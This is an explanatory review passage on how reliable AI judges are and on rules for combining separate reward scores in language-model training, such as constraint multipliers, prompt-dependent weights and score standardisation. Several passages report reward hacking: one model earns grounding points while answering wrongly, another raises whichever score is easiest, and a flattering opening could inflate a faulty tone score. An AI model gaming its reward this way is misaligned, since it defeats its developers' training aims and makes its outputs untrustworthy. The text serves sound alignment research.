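Judges also differ in how readily they accept answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Changes to the judge's design rarely affected how often it was right, but a more detailed prompt could reduce its leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models could change leniency by up to 56.1 points.

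Separate yes-or-no items do have an advantage when several criteria can apply at once. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), an AI judge tested each reasoning failure against several categories in order and gave it one label. Half of the failures fitted more than one category, so their labels depended on which test came first. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common type of failure for 11 of the 12 models studied. Recording a yes or no for every category would have avoided this dependence on order.

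Another proposed remedy is to make the judge quote evidence for each score, which a person could then check against the response. Camuffo and colleagues recommend extracting the evidence before scoring, but the experiments described here didn't compare this with direct scoring. Asking for reasons may not be enough, since the judges in Feuer and colleagues' study wrote a short justification for each criterion and most of the correlations were still above 0.93.

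### Learning from written critiques

A judge can also choose the right response for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the causes of the French Revolution. A human rater preferred the first response because the second contained historical errors. The AI judge also chose the first, but it called both responses accurate and praised the first for its structure.

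The researchers compared AI judges' critiques with ones that people had written for HelpSteer3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique failed to match the person's 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates may overstate how often the critiques were unsound, because a sound critique can make different points from a particular person's. The rates may also contain errors because an AI model did the matching, although similar methods were right about nine times in ten on a small labelled sample.

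The team then trained a judge to choose the right response, with a bonus if its critique made the same main points as the human one. Most datasets have no written critiques, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for the rest. The resulting judge did better on all seven tests than one trained only on verdicts, with an average accuracy of 63.4% compared with 61.6%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but this doesn't match its seven individual scores.)

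The difference was larger on programming problems, where automatic tests can check the answers. A language model solved 77.1% of the problems with a single attempt. This rose to 86.0% when the critique-trained judge picked the best of eight attempts, but fell to 75.0% when the other judge picked. Written reasons can therefore improve a judge considerably, but these critiques explained overall choices, so the study doesn't show whether the same training would keep scores on separate criteria apart.

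Human labels also helped a model judge which facts about a user were relevant. After Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on people's answers, the share of its "relevant" verdicts that matched the human majority rose from 27% to 61%. But it also marked fewer facts as relevant, and the share it found of the facts that people considered relevant fell from 94% to 67%.

### What people still need to do

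People may not need to write every rubric, since AI-written rubrics did about as well as human ones when the AI had a reference answer. Without one, the score fell by about four points, so someone with the right knowledge still needs to supply or check the reference answers. People also have to decide what counts as a good response, as physicians did for HealthBench.

An AI judge also needs regular checks against human scores. Sunkavalli found that 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47–0.56), yet the strictest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A constant difference in strictness cancels out when training compares responses to the same prompt. The difference matters if a developer sets a pass mark, or if a judge is so lenient that every response meets a criterion, leaving no differences on that criterion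 for training to use.

Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and correcting it with ten reduced the error to 167. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about particular essays. Asking the same judge repeatedly made its scores more stable but not more accurate. Model updates can undo a correction, and one update changed the average score by 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after an update would usually have detected four of the five changes that Sunkavalli studied.

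Developers can also run the halo test described earlier on AI judges. Adding a factual error to a response shouldn't lower its score for tone. Developers can run this test on thousands of responses, but people should check a sample of the edits to make sure the tone stayed the same.

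## How should separate scores be combined for training?

Rules that protect the most important score, such as a minimum for accuracy, have often worked better than adding up all the scores with fixed weights. But most of the evidence comes from small models, and a developer still has to decide which scores to protect and how strictly.

Separate scores have to be combined because training can only make a given response more likely or less likely. A helpful but inaccurate response should become more likely based on its helpfulness score and less likely based on its accuracy score. A rater giving an overall preference resolves this conflict without saying how, but a developer using separate scores has to write down a rule. Websites also need a rule for combining ratings. LessWrong counts only the overall vote towards karma, giving agreement no weight, while Slashdot's positive labels each added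 one point.

### One pair of responses under three rules

Suppose response A scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for accuracy, while response B scores 6 and 6.5.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.5 | 6.25 | A |
| Accuracy must be at least 5 | Fails | Passes | B |
| Weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for accuracy | 5.0 | 6.4 | B |

With weights that add up to 1, A wins whenever helpfulness gets more than about 0.45.

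The last two rules agree here, but they can give different results. Under the 0.2 and 0.8 weights, a response scoring 10 for helpfulness and 4.9 for accuracy would beat one scoring 5 and 5.5, by 5.92 to 5.4. The minimum accuracy score would rule out the first response however helpful it was.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists a strict order of priority, in which a lower-ranked score matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. If accuracy came first, a useless response with an accuracy of 6.6 would beat B. Another option is to train several models with different trade-offs and choose among them later.

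### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The team trained a reward model R on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" C on the harm labels, with positive costs for harmful responses. They then trained the language model to maximize the average of R while keeping the average of C below a limit.

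To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as an adjustable price on harm:

Combined score = R − λ × C

The developer chooses a limit on average harm, and training adjusts λ, the weight on harm, to meet it. λ rises when harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it, though never below zero. Suppose one response has a helpfulness score of 5 and a harm score of 3, and another has a helpfulness score of 3 and a harm score of 0. At λ = 0.5, the first response wins by 3.5 to 3. If the model's responses are still too harmful on average and λ rises to 1, the second wins by 3 to 2.

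After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to crowdworkers, and the model had also become more helpful. Each round included new data, and the later ones added prompts written to provoke harmful responses, so the improvement wasn't due to the multiplier alone. A narrower comparison tested the adjustable multiplier against seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the middle values gave a worse balance than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

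Dai and colleagues also collected overall preferences on the first round's responses and used them to train a model. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the model trained on separate labels. Crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. This is some of the better evidence for separate judgements, although the model trained on separate labels also had safe-or-unsafe labels.

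A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses make up for a dangerous one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace this limit. HC-RLHF aims for a guarantee that holds with high confidence, while RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

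### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are a poor fit for a chatbot that handles both medical questions and party invitations. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which scores each response on 19 dimensions. A small "gating network" reads the prompt and gives each dimension a weight. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1:

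Combined score = sum of (weight for this prompt × score on that dimension)

For a medical question, the network might weight helpfulness at 0.2 and accuracy at 0.8, so B would score higher. For an invitation, it might weight them at 0.7 and 0.3, and A would score higher, with 7.5 to B's 6.15.

Most of the 19 scores rose with response length, so a weighted sum would have favoured long responses regardless of the weights. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity.

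ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for a model about 40 times its size. But ArmoRM was trained on more data, and Wang and colleagues didn't report results for a version with fixed weights, so the gain could have come from the extra ratings rather than the gating network.

### Telling the model which dimensions won

A third approach postpones the trade-off until someone uses the model. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied it to image generators in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. For each pair of images, they recorded whether the preferred one won, lost or tied on each of five dimensions. They gave the model these results along with the prompt during training, then asked for a win on every dimension when generating new images.

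The method multiplies each difference in scores by +1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a tie. Applied to the earlier example with equal weights, the preference for A over B becomes:

0.5 × (+1) × (9 − 6) + 0.5 × (−1) × (4 − 6.5) = 2.75

An ordinary weighted sum gives a difference of only 0.25, because A's lower accuracy cancels most of its advantage. With the list, the model can learn that A is high in helpfulness and low in accuracy.

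The table shows how often automatic scorers scored each trained model's images higher than the original model's. All the methods used the same share of the data. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, and the average covers six scorers.

| Training method | Average | Aesthetics | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human choices | 66.7% | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| DPO without conflicting pairs | 78.7% | 84.1% | 62.8% |
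| Wins and losses given to the model | 81.1% | 91.8% | 57.6% |
| The same, without hiding dimensions at random | 80.1% | 96.0% | 49.2% |

Dropping the pairs on which dimensions conflicted gave 12.0 points of the 14.4-point gain, and the resulting images matched their prompts better. The new method did show an advantage when the researchers trained only on conflicting pairs, averaging 77.0% against 59.0% for DPO. Four of the six scorers had also supplied the training labels, which favours the new method. It still did much better than DPO on the other two, but Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can only be as good as the scorers that label the pairs.

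### Scores on different scales

Much of the work since 2025 on combining scores concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm generates several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of each response.

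A sum of raw scores can give a dimension far more or less influence than its weight suggests. If the developer in the earlier example recorded accuracy out of 1 instead of 10, A would beat B by 2.12 to 1.72 even with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a score's effective weight under GRPO is proportional to its chosen weight times its standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* (2026) identifies the same problem and proposes a correction based on the correlations between scores.

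The usual remedy is to standardise each score within the group before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a further benefit. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and one response fails both. GRPO gives the other response a credit of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. Standardising each score first gives it 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both. In a task using software tools, standardising first raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%.

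But standardising can also magnify trivial differences. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one reward for correctness and another for brevity, which only correct answers can earn. If all eight responses are correct and one scores 0.01 lower than the rest for brevity, that response gets a standardised score of −2.47. If four are correct and concise and four are wrong, each wrong one gets only −1.87. The slightly less concise response gets the larger penalty because its brevity score is the only difference in its group.

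Leng and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the secondary scores so that they can't reverse the order set by the main score. By default, the secondary scores also can't separate responses that all have the highest possible main score. Across 15 benchmarks, the method beat GDPO by more than four points on average for each of three models. Ignoring the secondary scores altogether raised the smallest model's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3, so a dimension can help on one task and harm another. They tested only one mixture of tasks, and four of the five secondary scores measured length.

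### Counting a quality twice

Standardising the scores doesn't prevent double counting. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. If a developer standardised both and added them to an unrelated score for tone, with equal weights, correctness and helpfulness would together account for about 80% of the variance in the total (3.88/4.88), compared with 67% if all three were unrelated.

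In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while training a small model to use tools. They estimated that correlations between rewards accounted for 34% of the variation in the sum of two rewards and 57% in the sum of four. This is a mistake if the scores measure the same quality, because that quality then gets too much weight. But if the developer values correctness and completeness separately, a response with both deserves credit for both.

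The team tried removing the overlap before applying the weights. With three rewards, the average reward during training rose by 3.8%, but accuracy on new problems didn't improve. The correction can also backfire. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the second gets a negative weight if their correlation exceeds:

2ab/(a² + b²)

The threshold is 0.55 for weights of 1.0 and 0.3. In a mathematics task where the two rewards correlated at about 0.98, training lowered the reward for correct formatting from 0.67 to 0.13.

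Bai, Liu and colleagues had more success with a related correction, which they combined with a new way of rescaling the scores (*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, 2026). They report better writing and instruction following after using both on LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. When two scores are nearly identical, though, it seems safer to merge them or drop one.

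### When a good score makes up for a serious fault

When scores are combined in a weighted sum, a model can earn points on one dimension while failing on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward that summed points for correctness and points for grounding an answer in evidence. A wrong answer could still earn the grounding points, and the developers report that the model exploited this.

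One solution is to give the secondary reward only if the response meets the standard for the main one. Liu and colleagues tried this with a reward for keeping solutions to competition mathematics problems under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam.

| Length reward | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
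| For any short response | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct responses only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Simply reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. The stricter rule improved accuracy less on the other four mathematics tests, where the change ranged from −0.4 to 1.9 points.

A stricter rule gives no reward unless a response passes every test. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward equal to the lowest of three pass-or-fail scores, for format, length and diversity. This stops one quality from making up for another, but the model gets no credit for partial improvement, because a response that fails one test gets the same zero as one that fails all three.

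Girgis and colleagues compared strict rules, fixed weights and adjustable limits on a model that plans routes for a simulated car. As in Safe RLHF, the adjustable limits use a multiplier that rises when the car breaks a rule too often. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 for any serious violation, such as causing a collision.

| Training reward | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 |
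| Equal weights | 0.490 |
| Weights chosen to address the starting model's faults | 0.623 |
| The driving score itself | 0.612 |
| Adjustable limits on violations | 0.774 |

Training with limits worked better than training on the score used for evaluation, but setting a limit does not guarantee that the model will meet it. The researchers aimed for 99% compliance with each rule, and the best model stayed within the drivable area in only 92.8% of these scenes.

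A pass-or-fail score can't show that some faults are worse than others. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity while also rewarding helpfulness. GPT-5 was more helpful than o3, an earlier model, and safer on requests that could have harmless or harmful purposes. The two models also differ in other ways, but OpenAI reports similar benefits in controlled experiments.

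### Exploiting the easiest score

Training tends to raise whichever score is easiest to raise. In the mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues, a smaller model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. Jang and colleagues found that image generators similarly improved on aesthetics rather than on matching the prompt, unless the researchers randomly hid some dimensions during training.

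A faulty scorer makes the combined score even easier to raise. If a tone scorer gives three extra points to any response that opens with a compliment, and all scores have equal weight, a compliment raises the total as much as a three-point improvement in accuracy. The experiments above didn't measure each scorer's errors, so they can't show whether models exploited the weakest scorer or just improved the easiest quality.

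Limits on individual scores can reduce a model's incentive to exploit scoring errors, because the model gains little from raising a score that has already met its target. Girgis and colleagues cite earlier work by Moskovitz and colleagues that used limits this way. But a limit still depends on the accuracy of its scorer. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test responses correctly, which leaves many errors to exploit. Their final figure for harmful responses is more convincing because it came from crowdworkers rather than that model.

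### Who sets the weights?

With all of these methods, developers still have to choose how to balance the dimensions. Safe RLHF replaces a weight with a limit, and the image method lets users choose which dimensions to favour. ArmoRM comes closest to avoiding the choice, because its gating network learned its weights from overall preferences. But overall preferences mix the dimensions together, so learning weights from them can bring back the mixing that separate scores were meant to remove.

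Suppose that in the earlier example, where raters preferred a charming response to an accurate one 60–40, each response scores 1 on its strong dimension and 0 on the other. The best-fitting weight on tone is then 0.41 higher than the weight on accuracy, which is the same advantage that a single overall score gave the charming response. If raters chose the charming response because they missed its error, the weights will reflect that mistake too.

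A developer can still inspect and change learned weights, but this is harder with a gating network, which can produce a different set of 19 weights for every prompt. Flattery could also affect the total without having its own dimension, by raising the helpfulness score.

A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to set limits on serious faults first, with advice from people who have relevant expertise or authority, and then learn the remaining weights from overall preferences between responses that meet those limits. The developer could then check the combined score on pairs in which the more charming response is wrong.
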